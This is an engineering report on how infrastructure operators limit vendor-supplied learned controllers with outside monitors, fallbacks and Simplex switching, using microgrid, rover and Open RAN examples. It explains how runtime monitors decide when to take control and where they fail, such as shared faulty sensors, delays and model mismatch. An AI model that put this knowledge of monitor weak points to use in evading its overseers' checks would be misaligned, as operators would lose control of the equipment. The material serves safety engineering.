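# Limiting vendor-supplied learned controllers in critical infrastructure

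## Slow layers, fast loops and what it means to limit a controller

Mobile networks, power grids and cooling plants depend on automatic controllers, which are devices or programs that read measurements and send commands to equipment without waiting for a person. Engineers wrote the rules of most such controllers by hand. Operators, the organisations that run the infrastructure and are responsible for it, increasingly also use learned controllers, whose rules come from training on data or from trial and error. Often another company, the vendor, supplies and updates the learned controller. The operator then has to limit software that it did not write and mostly cannot read.

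The common arrangement divides the work by speed. A slow layer sets goals and limits over seconds to days, and a fast loop measures and acts within those limits over milliseconds to minutes. When the learned controller fails or loses contact, a fallback takes over, which can be a simpler controller, a stored command or a default limit.

### Loops, setpoints and timescales

A feedback loop repeatedly measures, decides and acts. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on computers that run physical equipment, divides this work among a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures some property. The controller works out a command from the reading and a target value, called the setpoint. The actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, carries out the command, and the next measurement shows its effect. If the setpoint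 in an equipment room is 22°C, the controller speeds up the fan when the sensor reads 23°C and slows it down at 21°C.

Control loops are nested, with one loop supplying another's setpoint, and NIST gives their cycle times as milliseconds to minutes. In one of NIST's example layouts, a control centre reads its remote sites every 5 or 60 seconds and sends new setpoints as needed, while devices at each site run the local process.

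Control is split into slow and fast layers mainly because a broad view takes time to compute. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) illustrates this with a widely used way of controlling aircraft. Guidance plans a whole trajectory and revises it at a low rate, while control applies forces at a high rate to keep the aircraft stable on that trajectory. Planning takes too long to repeat as often as stability requires, so the fast layer has only simple rules to work with. The paper finds the same pattern in power grids and the internet. Distance and human reaction time are also reasons for the split. A command that has to cross a wide network may arrive late, and *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds as a job for which people are physically too slow. People can still set the goals and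 safety limits in advance, which the paper calls human-in-command. The range of timescales is even wider in telecommunications. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes radio controllers that work within milliseconds alongside systems that place services over minutes or hours. Open RAN, an architecture for mobile radio networks, has separate controllers for slower and faster decisions.

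Information about limits must also pass upwards, because a slow layer usually works with a simplified model of the equipment and can set targets the equipment cannot safely meet. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for passing the lower layer's limits up to the planner, and a computable figure for how closely the lower layer follows the plan. For example, if the fast loop holds a room within 0.5°C of the setpoint, and the room must stay below 26°C, the slow layer may choose no setpoint above 25.5°C. The proof covers linear systems with a tracking controller designed for the purpose. A vendor's trained controller has no such figure unless someone has measured or proved one.

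### Why an operator often cannot inspect what it bought

An engineer programming the equipment room might write a rule that raises the fan speed by a tenth when the temperature exceeds 23°C. Anyone can read that rule and predict what it will do. A learned controller contains no such rule. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, describes machine learning as learning from data without explicit programming. Training a neural network produces a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns readings into commands. Vendors commonly keep the weights to themselves. An operator who obtained them would still find no rule to read, and Belter and Głąbowski add that this lack of rules hampers older methods of spotting conflicts between controllers,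 which start from known rules. Tools for explaining learned models exist, but CISA treats their adequacy for industrial control as an open question.

Updates make inspection even harder. New weights can change the controller's response to every reading while the product's name, interface and manual stay the same, so a month of good performance before an update is evidence about the old version. Performance can also decline without an update. CISA lists this risk as model drift, in which a change in the plant produces data unlike the training data and the model becomes less accurate. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that under entirely new conditions, a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

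An operator can still limit the controller from outside. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on outside checks, notes that methods for verifying new kinds of controller have trailed the controllers themselves by years to decades. A filter between the controller and the equipment shortens the wait, because engineers can design and verify it separately and leave the main controller to pursue performance. A component called the monitor compares the system's state, or a proposed command, with the limits. It can be ordinary software, and it need not change when the vendor sends new weights. How much protection it gives depends on what the limits apply to.

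### Command limits and outcome limits

A command limit bounds what a controller may order, such as a maximum power or a minimum fan speed. An outcome limit bounds what may happen in the system, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum data rate. In Matni and colleagues' notation, the command u must stay in a permitted set U, and the system's state x must stay in a permitted set X. The state can leave X even when every command stays in U.

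Suppose the equipment room is at 22°C and must not exceed 26°C. The learned controller may choose any fan speed between a permitted minimum and maximum, and at the minimum the room warms by 0.5°C a minute. If the controller holds the fan at the minimum, every command is within the permitted range, but the room uses up its 4°C margin in eight minutes. A slow layer that reads the temperature and updates the limits every 15 minutes could measure 22°C at one reading and, if the warming continues at the same rate, 29.5°C at the next.

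An operator with only the slow layer could still protect the room by raising the minimum fan speed until the room could warm by no more than 4°C in 15 minutes, or about 0.27°C a minute. The operator would then pay for the extra air whether or not the room needed it, and would also have to assume that the equipment gave off no more heat than at the last reading. A fast temperature check avoids most of the cost of the extra air, because the controller can use the full range of fan speeds until the room actually warms.

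The check has to act well before 26°C. Suppose it reads the thermometer once a minute, and the fans at full speed need two minutes to stop the warming. The temperature can then keep rising for up to three minutes after it crosses the check's threshold, so the threshold should be 26 − 0.5 × 3 = 24.5°C. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that, because of inertia and delays, a safety controller may receive control too late to prevent a violation. The handover should therefore come at the edge of the recoverable set, the states from which the safety controller is certain to keep the system safe. This set is smaller than the set of states within the limit. The same paper shows with a counterexample that this rule sometimes takes control from a controller that would have done no harm, as it would here from one that was about to speed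 up the fans at 24.6°C.

Checking a command limit takes only the command and the permitted range, but checking an outcome limit takes a measurement and a model of what happens next, both of which can be wrong. To guarantee safety, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires that every state a command could lead to is safe and leaves at least one safe command for the next step. The model used for the check must cover everything in the real system that matters for safety, including uncertainty, and the paper considers the approach inapplicable where nobody has such a model. For the measurements, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned control of machines, calls for fresh estimates of the system's state with justified bounds on their error. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a filter that shares the main controller's corrupted inputs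 can fail along with it. For example, one thermometer stuck at 22°C would give the same wrong reading to the learned controller and the fast check, and a second thermometer for the check is a cheap remedy.

### Four ways to enforce a limit

Clipping brings each number in a command back within its own permitted range, so an order for 120 per cent fan speed becomes 100 per cent. Projection considers the command as a whole and replaces it with the nearest one that breaks no limit. Switching transfers control from the learned controller to another, usually simpler, one. The best-known switching design is Simplex, which pairs an untrusted controller with a verified one. Masking lets the learned controller choose only from pre-approved options.

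Clipping and projection give the same answer for a single number with a fixed range, but they can differ when a limit links several numbers. For example, two batteries may each deliver up to 5 kW through a shared cable rated at 8 kW, and a learned controller orders 6 kW from the first and 5 kW from the second. Clipping reduces the orders to 5 kW each, which overloads the cable. Projection chooses the nearest permitted command, which is 4.5 kW from the first and 3.5 kW from the second.

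Projection disturbs the main controller least. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes projection's interventions as smoother than those of switching. However, the filter must solve an optimisation problem in time on every cycle, and sometimes the problem has no solution. Krasowski and colleagues describe one fallback, in which the system keeps following the already checked plan from the previous cycle until it reaches a state that it can hold indefinitely or the problem becomes solvable again. Switching needs less computation at the critical moment but more design work beforehand. *Physical AI* lists what a safe switch needs: a region from which the backup can recover, enough lead time for sensing and switching delays, and rules for handing control back without switching rapidly back and forth.

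Masking is harder to apply to a vendor's controller than clipping, projection or switching. Those three methods act on a command after it leaves the vendor's software, so the operator can install them without the vendor's help. Masking works only if the product accepts a list of permitted choices and the operator can compute a reasonably full list quickly enough. The list needs to be reasonably full because a learned controller with only one or two choices has little or nothing to optimise.

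Experiments have not shown which method an operator should prefer. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two standard exercises, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone. All three methods kept the system safe. Replacing unsafe commands, which includes handing that step to a failsafe controller, gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. These exercises are very different from running a substation, so the results may not carry over. Of the 47 earlier works the team reviewed, six dealt with power systems, and all six relied on high-fidelity simulators.

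### When switching off makes things worse

A factory press has an obvious safe state because cutting the power stops it. Much infrastructure has none, because people and other systems depend on the service continuing. Switching off the fan in the equipment room lets the temperature rise toward 26°C. NIST describes a larger example in the power grid. A fault in a microwave communications link leaves the control centre unable to monitor the grid. As a result, a large generating unit goes offline, a transmission substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that can reach oil and gas production, refineries and water treatment. Taking the generator offline may well protect it, but the grid loses its output when the control centre can do little about it.

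Systems of this kind need a reduced mode, in which the service continues with less performance or less automation. NIST describes stepping down from full automation to an emergency mode, in which people do more of the work, and then to manual operation. For learned controllers, CISA asks for mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control without disrupting critical operations. In the equipment room, the reduced mode might be a fixed high fan speed, which wastes electricity but keeps the equipment cool.

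A reduced mode works only if something triggers it and something or somebody can run it. *Towards Safe World Models* observes that an alarm does neither, and that the system needs a backup and a condition for switching to it. In the equipment room, an alarm at 24.5°C would leave a technician one minute to order full fan speed, because the fans take two more minutes to stop the warming. Manual operation also depends on practice, and CISA warns that staff who rely on automation can lose the ability to run equipment by hand.

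### Questions to put to any such system

Whether the learned controller runs a base station, a battery or a chiller, four questions bring out how far the operator really limits it.

The operator, a network company, a regulator or the vendor may set the limit. If the operator leaves the choice to the vendor, it has little beyond the vendor's assurance that the limit is appropriate, unless it can check the figure independently.

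The vendor's next update can change a limit enforced in the vendor's own software, but not one enforced in a separate device or in the equipment itself. A separate device, however, may receive only the command and no information about its outcome.

A limit's usefulness depends partly on how often a person or system updates it. The equipment room needed an update in under eight minutes but got one only every fifteen. Belter and Głąbowski argue that approvals can also become outdated, since a decision that was acceptable when the system checked it may no longer be acceptable at execution if another controller has acted or the load has changed. They propose that each approval state how long it is valid and which changes require a new check.

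Links fail, and CISA notes that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work at all. When a link drops, a device can keep the last limit it received, switch to a stored default or hand control to a local program. Keeping the last limit preserves the service, but a minimum fan speed chosen for a cool night can be too low by noon. A cautious default reduces performance somewhat every time the link drops.

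## Simplex: an untrusted controller beside a verified one

Simplex, the best-known switching design, transfers control from an untrusted controller to a verified one while the equipment keeps running. The untrusted controller stays in control only as long as the verified one could still return the system to safe operation. Engineers devised Simplex for testing and upgrading control software, where they faced a problem similar to that of an operator who receives a learned controller from a vendor.

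### From software upgrades to neural networks

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces Simplex to a 1994 paper in which Sha and colleagues proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented it in 1998 as a way to upgrade a control system online. The title of Sha's 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, states the principle. Engineers have to prove the safety of the simple controller and the switch, but not of the new controller.

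Simplex has three parts, whose names vary between papers. The untrusted part, here the learned controller, is called the "advanced" or "high-performance" controller. The fallback is called the "baseline", "safe" or "backup" controller. A decision module combines the monitor with the switch. In the original version, the switch worked in one direction only. After the fallback took over, the advanced controller stayed off until somebody re-enabled it by hand, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019).

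Researchers now propose Simplex for much less predictable software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the runtime layer of a scheme for vehicles and robots that contain large language models and similar systems. Even there, the large models assist with perception and planning but do not control the machine directly. The scheme is a research agenda, so it adds no evidence that Simplex works at that scale.

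### The recoverable region

Everything else in Simplex depends on finding the recoverable region, the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe.

Phan and colleagues give the example of a small rover whose fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. It has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.2 m at full speed and 0.05 m at half speed. They add 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for blind spots between the sensors. The rover is recoverable at full speed only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away, while at half speed 0.26 m is enough. A monitor that checked only distance would always have to assume full speed and require 0.41 m.

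Let x be the state, u a command, and f(x, u) the state one step later. Let β(x) be the command the fallback gives in state x. The recoverable region R is the largest set of safe states such that if x is in R, then f(x, β(x)) is also in R. Once the fallback has control inside R, the system never leaves R.

Few systems have a formula as simple as the braking distance. For the rest, engineers look for a function that gives each state a single number, and they use the number to mark out a region that is certain to lie inside R. A Lyapunov function V is the older kind, and it behaves much like energy in a system with friction. With x measured as the deviation from the desired state, V must satisfy three conditions:

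- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- dV/dt < 0 for every other x while the fallback is in control

Since V can only fall, a system that starts in the set of states where V(x) ≤ c stays there. The engineer picks the largest c for which this set contains no unsafe state. Suppose the equipment with the fallback in control is a linear system, dx/dt = Ax for a matrix A. The standard way to find V is then to choose a matrix Q for which xᵀQx is positive whenever x is not zero, and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for the matrix P. The function V(x) = xᵀPx falls at the rate xᵀQx.

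The resulting region is an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, so it leaves out some states allowed by the rectangular limits that operators usually write. Suppose two quantities must each stay within ±10 and V = x₁² + x₂². The largest usable c is 100, which gives a circle of radius 10 that covers about 79 per cent of the permitted square. The state (9, 9) is within both limits, but V is 162 there, so the monitor would already have switched to the verified controller.

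A barrier certificate h asks for less. The system need not move toward the desired state, as long as it does not cross into the unsafe states. In the form that Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use, h is negative on every unsafe state, and under the fallback's commands it satisfies

∇h(x)ᵀ f(x, u) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0.

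Here f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes, because time is now continuous. The gradient ∇h contains the rate of change of h with respect to each part of the state, so the first term is the rate of change of h over time. The function σ is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The value of h may therefore fall while it is well above zero, but it cannot fall below zero, and the states with h > 0 all belong to the recoverable region. One way to find h is to start from the best Lyapunov ellipse and use an optimisation program to stretch it into other shapes. All of these guarantees depend on trustworthy measurements of the system's state.

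### What a delay costs

The switching point must allow for delay, as the 24.5°C threshold did in the equipment room. Suppose a quantity must stay between −10 and +10. The learned controller can move it by up to 3 units a second, detection and switching take 1 second, and the fallback needs 1 more unit to stop it. The system must then switch at 10 − 3 × 1 − 1 = 6. A 2-second delay lowers the switching point to 10 − 3 × 2 − 1 = 3, and a 3-second delay lowers it to zero, which leaves the learned controller no room to operate.

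Each extra second of delay thus narrows the learned controller's range by 3 units on either side, even if the controller never misbehaves. An operator can recover some of that range with a command limit. If a rate limiter in front of the equipment holds the learned controller to 1.5 units a second, the switch can happen at 7.5 with a 1-second delay and at 6 with a 2-second delay. The learned controller then responds more slowly everywhere, including in the middle of the range, where nothing is at risk.

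The calculation assumes that the learned controller always heads for the limit at full speed. This corresponds to the simplest of three techniques that Phan and colleagues list, in which the recoverable region shrinks by the time step multiplied by the maximum rate of change. The other two use the actual command. If the equipment behaves deterministically, the monitor can simulate one step ahead and check where the command leads. Otherwise, it can compute every state the system might reach in one step. In the example, suppose that a command runs for one second and the quantity is at 7. A command to move outward at 1 unit a second leads to 8, from which the fallback can still stop in time. The simulation would therefore allow a command that the fixed threshold at 6 would block.

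### Giving control back, and retraining

An operator that pays for a learned controller does not want one bad command to disable it permanently, so Phan and colleagues added a rule for returning control to it. The decision module can simulate the learned controller for a number of steps and return control if no new takeover would follow, or it can wait until the state is far enough from the switching boundary. Their rover uses the second method. At full speed, the fallback takes over when an obstacle comes within 0.41 m, and the learned controller resumes only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The choice of return rule does not affect safety, because the takeover rule still applies from the next step on.

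Their second addition is to retrain the learned controller while the fallback drives. The learned controller keeps computing commands, which never reach the equipment. A simulation works out what each command would have done, and the training program penalises those that would have led out of the recoverable region. The rover's fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 updates to the network. The team then ran the old and new networks without the fallback from the same 1,000 starting points. The old network gave an unrecoverable command in 100 of these runs and the retrained one in 8, while the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The improvement was not steady. After 20,000 updates the network gave fewer dangerous commands than at the start, but it ran out of time more often and its average score was slightly worse.

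A further experiment trained networks to balance a pendulum and compared two ways of handling their mistakes. In one group, the training program replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one from the fallback and taught the network the safe command. In the other, it penalised the unrecoverable command. When tested afterwards from 1,000 starting points, the networks from the first group gave an unrecoverable command in every run, and those from the second in none. A vendor's controller trained behind a safety filter may likewise depend on the filter, which is a reason to ask the vendor how it handled unsafe commands in training.

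This retraining changes the weights, so it is usually the vendor's job. It also produces a new version of the controller, which raises the questions covered in "Admitting and updating a vendor's controller". The rule for handing control back does not involve the weights. Its simulated form requires only querying the controller without acting on its output, and its distance form does not require querying the controller at all.

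### Checking a plan instead of proving the fallback

Classic Simplex requires engineers to prove the fallback safe instead of the new controller, but that proof can also be hard. For linear equipment with linear limits, engineers can compute a fallback and its switching rule directly. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that no such method exists for nonlinear equipment. Their design removes the need to prove the fallback safe in advance. It allows both controllers to be wrong, because the decision module checks their plans while the system runs.

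At each step, the learned controller proposes one command. The fallback builds a sequence that starts with this command and ends in a state the system can hold indefinitely. The decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the equipment. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

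Suppose the range is ±10, as before, each step lasts one second, and the quantity is at 5 when the learned controller orders +3. The fallback completes the plan as +3, +1, 0, which would take the quantity to 8, then to 9, and hold it there. The module accepts the plan, and the quantity moves to 8. The learned controller then orders +3 again. Any plan starting with that step would reach 11, so the module rejects it and carries out the stored +1 and then 0. The quantity stops at 9, although nobody had proved anything about the fallback beforehand.

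Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems about the design. The first is that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, provided it starts with a stored sequence that is safe forever and the decision module accepts only such sequences. A module that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem, so the second gives conditions under which the learned controller's command always goes through: the learned controller gives only recoverable commands, the fallback finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. The team applied the design to groups of robots and to simulated F-16 aircraft. In one scenario, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart, whereas the neural networks on their own had caused a collision.

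The proof must now show that the check uses an accurate model of the equipment and finishes within the control period often enough to be useful, since the stored plan takes over whenever the check times out. Every plan must also end in a safe state, such as a car stopped at the roadside or a drone on the ground.

### A microgrid with a neural voltage controller

In the study closest to critical infrastructure, Damare and colleagues used a neural network to control a voltage in a microgrid. A microgrid is a local group of generators, batteries and loads that can run connected to the main grid or on its own (islanded mode). The team modelled one with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery in RTDS, a real-time simulator that the power industry uses. The neural network controlled the inverter, which connects the solar panels to the rest of the microgrid. The outcome limit was ±3 per cent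 of 480 volts, or 465.6 to 494.4 volts, and applied to one of the two components into which engineers split an alternating voltage.

The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional rule that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power. The neural network had the same inputs and outputs, and four hidden layers of 128 units each. It learned by trial and error from a million simulated steps, which took about two hours. Training deducted 1,000 points for a command that would trigger a takeover, awarded 100 for bringing the voltage to within a small tolerance of 480 volts, and otherwise deducted more points the further the voltage was from that target.

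For the switching rule, the team estimates what the barrier certificate h will be at the end of the next control period, which lasts 3.2 milliseconds. The estimate is a Taylor expansion, a sum that extrapolates from the present value and its rates of change:

ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + h⁽¹⁾(x, u) η + h⁽²⁾(x, u) η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾(x, u) ηⁿ/n!

Here η is the length of the control period, h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th time derivative of h under command u, and λ(u) is the estimate's largest possible error. The fallback takes over if ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0 or if, within one period, the state might leave the range of states for which λ holds.

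In the delay example, let h(x) = 81 − x², which reaches zero at 9, the last point from which the fallback can stop in time. (A full certificate would include the speed as well.) At x = 6, with the quantity rising by 3 units a second and a period of 1 second, h is 45, its first derivative is −36 and its second is −18. The estimate is 45 − 36 − 9 = 0, so the switch comes at 6, as before. In the microgrid, the certificates were polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms. Evaluating a polynomial takes far less computation than finding every state the system might reach.

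Damare and colleagues first compared the two controllers from the same 100 starting states in each of three configurations. The learned controller brought the voltage to within 1 volt of the target sooner and then kept it closer to the target.

| Configuration | Time to reach target, learned | Time to reach target, droop | Mean deviation after that, learned | Mean deviation after that, droop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
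| Grid-connected, solar only | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 0.11 V | 0.42 V |
| Islanded, solar and diesel | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 0.13 V | 0.51 V |
| Islanded, solar, diesel and battery | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 0.15 V | 0.58 V |

The fallback never had to take over in these runs, so they show the value of the learned controller but don't test the protection. To test it, the team replaced the learned controller with a dummy that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the system switched to the fallback at 492.1 volts on average, 0.46 per cent below the limit and about three control periods before the voltage would have crossed it. The untrusted controller could therefore use about 84 per cent of the permitted deviation above 480 volts before the fallback took over.

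The team also used an attack algorithm to search for states in which the trained network gives a dangerous command. Starting from 100,000 states in each of the three configurations, it found eight, six and five such states. All of them led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the fallback in place. Ordinary testing would probably have missed these rare failures, since 100 runs per configuration had found none. Control returned to the network after 7 to 19 periods on average, depending on the configuration and on how cautious the handback rule was.

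Changes in the equipment reduce performance but not safety. A network trained for the solar-only configuration still brought the voltage to the target when the team added the diesel generator, but its mean deviation was 4.7 times as large as with solar alone. Networks also kept the voltage within tolerance when generators disconnected during a run, with a drop of less than 0.2 per cent.

The network ran on a computer off campus. A round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the control period, so every command arrived one period late. The decision module was inside the simulator and checked each command against the current state. A vendor's controller in a remote data centre could work the same way if the check and the fallback are located beside the equipment.

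The proof covers equations that the team wrote in MATLAB, while the tests ran in the more detailed simulator. Under the fallback, the voltages in the two models differed by 0.04 to 0.12 per cent on average and by at most 0.21 per cent, which is small compared with a limit of 3 per cent. The study covers only runs in which the battery stays in one mode, because switching between charging and discharging changes the equations. The proof also excludes noise and other uncertainty in the equipment's behaviour. Like the six power-system studies in Krasowski and colleagues' review, this one involved no live network.

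### Physical machines

Simulation doesn't show how well the guarantee holds when the equipment behaves differently from its model. Nesti and colleagues built Simplex into two physical systems, a pendulum balancing on a rotating arm and a wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Both controllers ran on one chip, which a hypervisor (a thin layer of software) divided into two isolated parts. The neural network ran in one part, under an ordinary operating system such as Linux. The other part contained the monitor and the fallback controller and handled the sensors and motors. It can use an operating system with predictable timing. The fallback can still act if the network crashes, responds late or is compromised by an intruder.

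The two machines used different monitors. For the pendulum, the team could write down the equations and derive a Lyapunov ellipse. Nobody could write equations for every unsafe situation the rover might face, so the team used a safety envelope, which can limit the speed and the distance to obstacles. The team concluded that the design handled the network's unsafe behaviour in both cases, but the rover's envelope is based on engineering judgement about margins, without a proof that the fallback can always recover.

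*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a proof can differ from real behavior. The paper's delivery robot must stay within 1 m of its path. It has two fallbacks, one that can recover from more states and one that recovers sooner. Before deployment, the team computed the region of states from which each fallback can recover, separately for many ranges of path curvature. At runtime, the monitor combines only the regions for the curvature just ahead, so the limits for a sharp bend don't apply on a straight stretch. The monitor allows a proposed command if either fallback could recover from the resulting state.

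The team reversed the robot's steering command to provoke takeovers. In a simulation with the same equations as the proof, looking one 0.05-second period ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m of the path in all 1,000 runs of each set-up. With two fallbacks, the takeover came at an average of 0.439 m from the path, against 0.406 m and 0.392 m with either one alone, so the second fallback let the robot go a few centimetres farther from the path before the takeover.

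The guarantee failed in a more realistic simulator with slipping wheels and noisy sensors. With a horizon of one period, the robot strayed by as much as 3.3 m in simulation and 11.4 m on the real machine. A horizon of ten periods kept the simulated robot within the limit, but on the real machine the pair of fallbacks still exceeded it in 3 of 43 takeovers, with a largest deviation of 1.11 m. Only a horizon of fifteen periods, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within the limit in every configuration, with deviations of at most 0.68 m.

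Jäger and colleagues then drove the robot around an urban track three times with a neural network in control and a horizon of twelve periods. It never strayed more than 0.42 m. Three runs are few, and twelve periods is shorter than the only horizon that had held throughout the earlier tests. More importantly, the team found its margin by trial on that robot. The proof had not shown that one period would be too short, and an operator whose equipment differs from its model would have to find the right margin by trial too. The computation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the control period of 50 milliseconds.

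### Over-caution, chattering and missing fallbacks

Critics of Simplex complain that its regions are too small. When a region leaves out safe states, the fallback takes over in them unnecessarily, and the operator loses the performance it bought. One remedy is to compute tighter regions, which the microgrid study suggests is possible where the model is simple and accurate. Another is to design the fallback so that its region is large. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) objects that existing design methods for fallbacks neither maximise the region nor set a deadline for recovery. Its method searches for the fallback with the largest region that the system cannot leave, while requiring V to fall by at least a fraction α at every step. With α = 0.5, V drops from 100 to below 1 within seven steps, so an operator could state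 how long a recovery may take. The method relies on a linear approximation of the equipment around its normal operating point.

A less cautious monitor also requires more computation and more assumptions. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes of computation to verify one setting of one fallback, and they examined 24 settings. Their larger regions are valid only if the monitor knows the curvature of the path ahead, and an estimate that smooths out sensor noise can miss a sharp bend.

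Chattering is rapid switching between the two controllers at the boundary. It wears out equipment, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. The usual remedy is a gap between the two switching points. In the delay example, the fallback could take over at 6 and hand back control at 3. Phan and colleagues found that the exact width of the gap made little difference, and Jäger and colleagues saw no systematic effect from theirs. Blending the two controllers' commands gives smoother transitions, but engineers then have to prove that the blend is safe, and two sensible commands can cancel each other out.

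The replies are weaker for plants that have no good fallback. Phan and colleagues include an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. If the learned controller gives too much insulin, nothing can remove it, and the fallback can at most turn off the pump. Simplex can still work there, but only if the monitor predicts a dose's effect well before the patient's blood sugar falls. In a simulation with a deliberately under-trained network, the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and, after retraining, in none of the remaining 9,600. Retraining improved the network but did not make the fallback stronger.

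Infrastructure is an intermediate case between the rover and the pump. A power network or a base station has no equivalent of braking to a halt (the section on xTRUCE describes what a mobile network can do instead), but it often has a conventional controller that ran the equipment before the learned one was installed. The microgrid's droop controller was one example, and it kept the voltage within limits, though less closely than the learned controller did. An operator who removes the old controller to save money, or leaves it untested for years, gives up the part of Simplex that the guarantee depends on.

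## Open RAN: operator policies and third-party applications

A radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and software that connect phones to the rest of a mobile network. Its control software traditionally came as a closed product from the equipment supplier. Open RAN lets an operator buy a base station from one company and the application that tunes it from another, using interfaces standardised by the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group. The operator adds these applications on top of a stored configuration, which the network can fall back on to run without learned controllers.

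The operator guides these applications through policies, which set a goal or limit for part of the network. The platform checks a policy's format when it arrives but does much less to verify that an application follows it.

### Three speeds of control

Open RAN divides control between the base station and two platforms, as *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) describes. Each platform is a RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC) and hosts applications that third parties can write.

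| Where control happens | Typical time per loop | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time RIC | More than 1 second | rApps |
| Near-real-time RIC | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | xApps |
| Base station | Less than 10 milliseconds | Built-in software |

The non-real-time RIC sends policies to the near-real-time RIC over the A1 interface. It can also send information such as a phone's position and speed. This may improve an xApp's decisions, but the xApp must be able to work without it. xApps use the E2 interface to read measurements from the base station and send it commands. The O1 management interface carries the stored configuration to the network and returns performance measurements. The base station has a central unit that manages connections, a distributed unit that assigns radio resources, and a radio unit at the antenna.

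An xApp's time budget has to cover more than the time it takes to decide. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of decision software for network control, counts data collection, communication, waiting, control and observation against the same budget. If measurements take 3 milliseconds to arrive and a command takes another 3 to reach the base station, a 10-millisecond loop leaves 4 milliseconds for everything else.

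For faster loops, researchers have proposed dApps, distributed applications that would run at the base station's speed. In autumn 2026, Li and colleagues still placed dApps outside the standardised two-RIC hierarchy. A dApp with a 1-millisecond loop could act ten times during the fastest xApp cycle, so any limit on its commands would have to be in the base station too.

The rApps in the slow layer can come from vendors as well as the operator, and they can also be learned controllers. The O-RAN Software Community (O-RAN SC) develops open-source versions of both RICs. Its *Requirements for the Non-RT RIC project* lists support for training models that generate policies. One vendor's learned rApp may therefore set the goals for another vendor's learned xApp. The operator supplies the intent, a high-level statement of the service the network should deliver, such as a contracted data rate for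 a group of users. The operator also has to decide which rApps may write which policies. O-RAN SC's current policy software can call an external access check before it accepts a request, but this check is optional.

### One policy from creation to effect

In 2025 ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published the O-RAN Alliance's rules for A1 as a set of volumes, all titled *A1 interface*. The volume on general principles defines a policy as a statement of goals that leaves open how to reach them. The volume on type definitions sets out nine types of policy, covering matters such as service quality, which cell a phone uses, load balancing and energy saving.

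Suppose an rApp finds that cell 31 is using 95 per cent of its radio capacity. One of ETSI's examples fits this situation. Without the codes for country and network, and slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
{
  "scope": { "cellId": 31 },
  "lbObjectives": { "targetPrbUsg": 80, "prbUsgType": 1 },
  "lbResources": { "cellIdList": [32, 33, 34] }
}
```

The scope identifies the part of the network the policy applies to. The goal is to use 80 per cent of the cell's physical resource blocks, the units in which a base station assigns radio capacity. Type 1 means average use for data sent to phones. The last line lists the cells that may take over some of the load.

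The rApp passes the policy to a management service in the non-real-time RIC. The sample request in O-RAN SC's *A1 Policy Management API* includes the policy type, the near-real-time RIC that should receive the policy and the rApp's name. Each policy has one owner and one destination, according to O-RAN SC's *O-RAN A1 Interface*. An operator with 20 near-real-time RICs would therefore need 20 policies to apply one rule everywhere.

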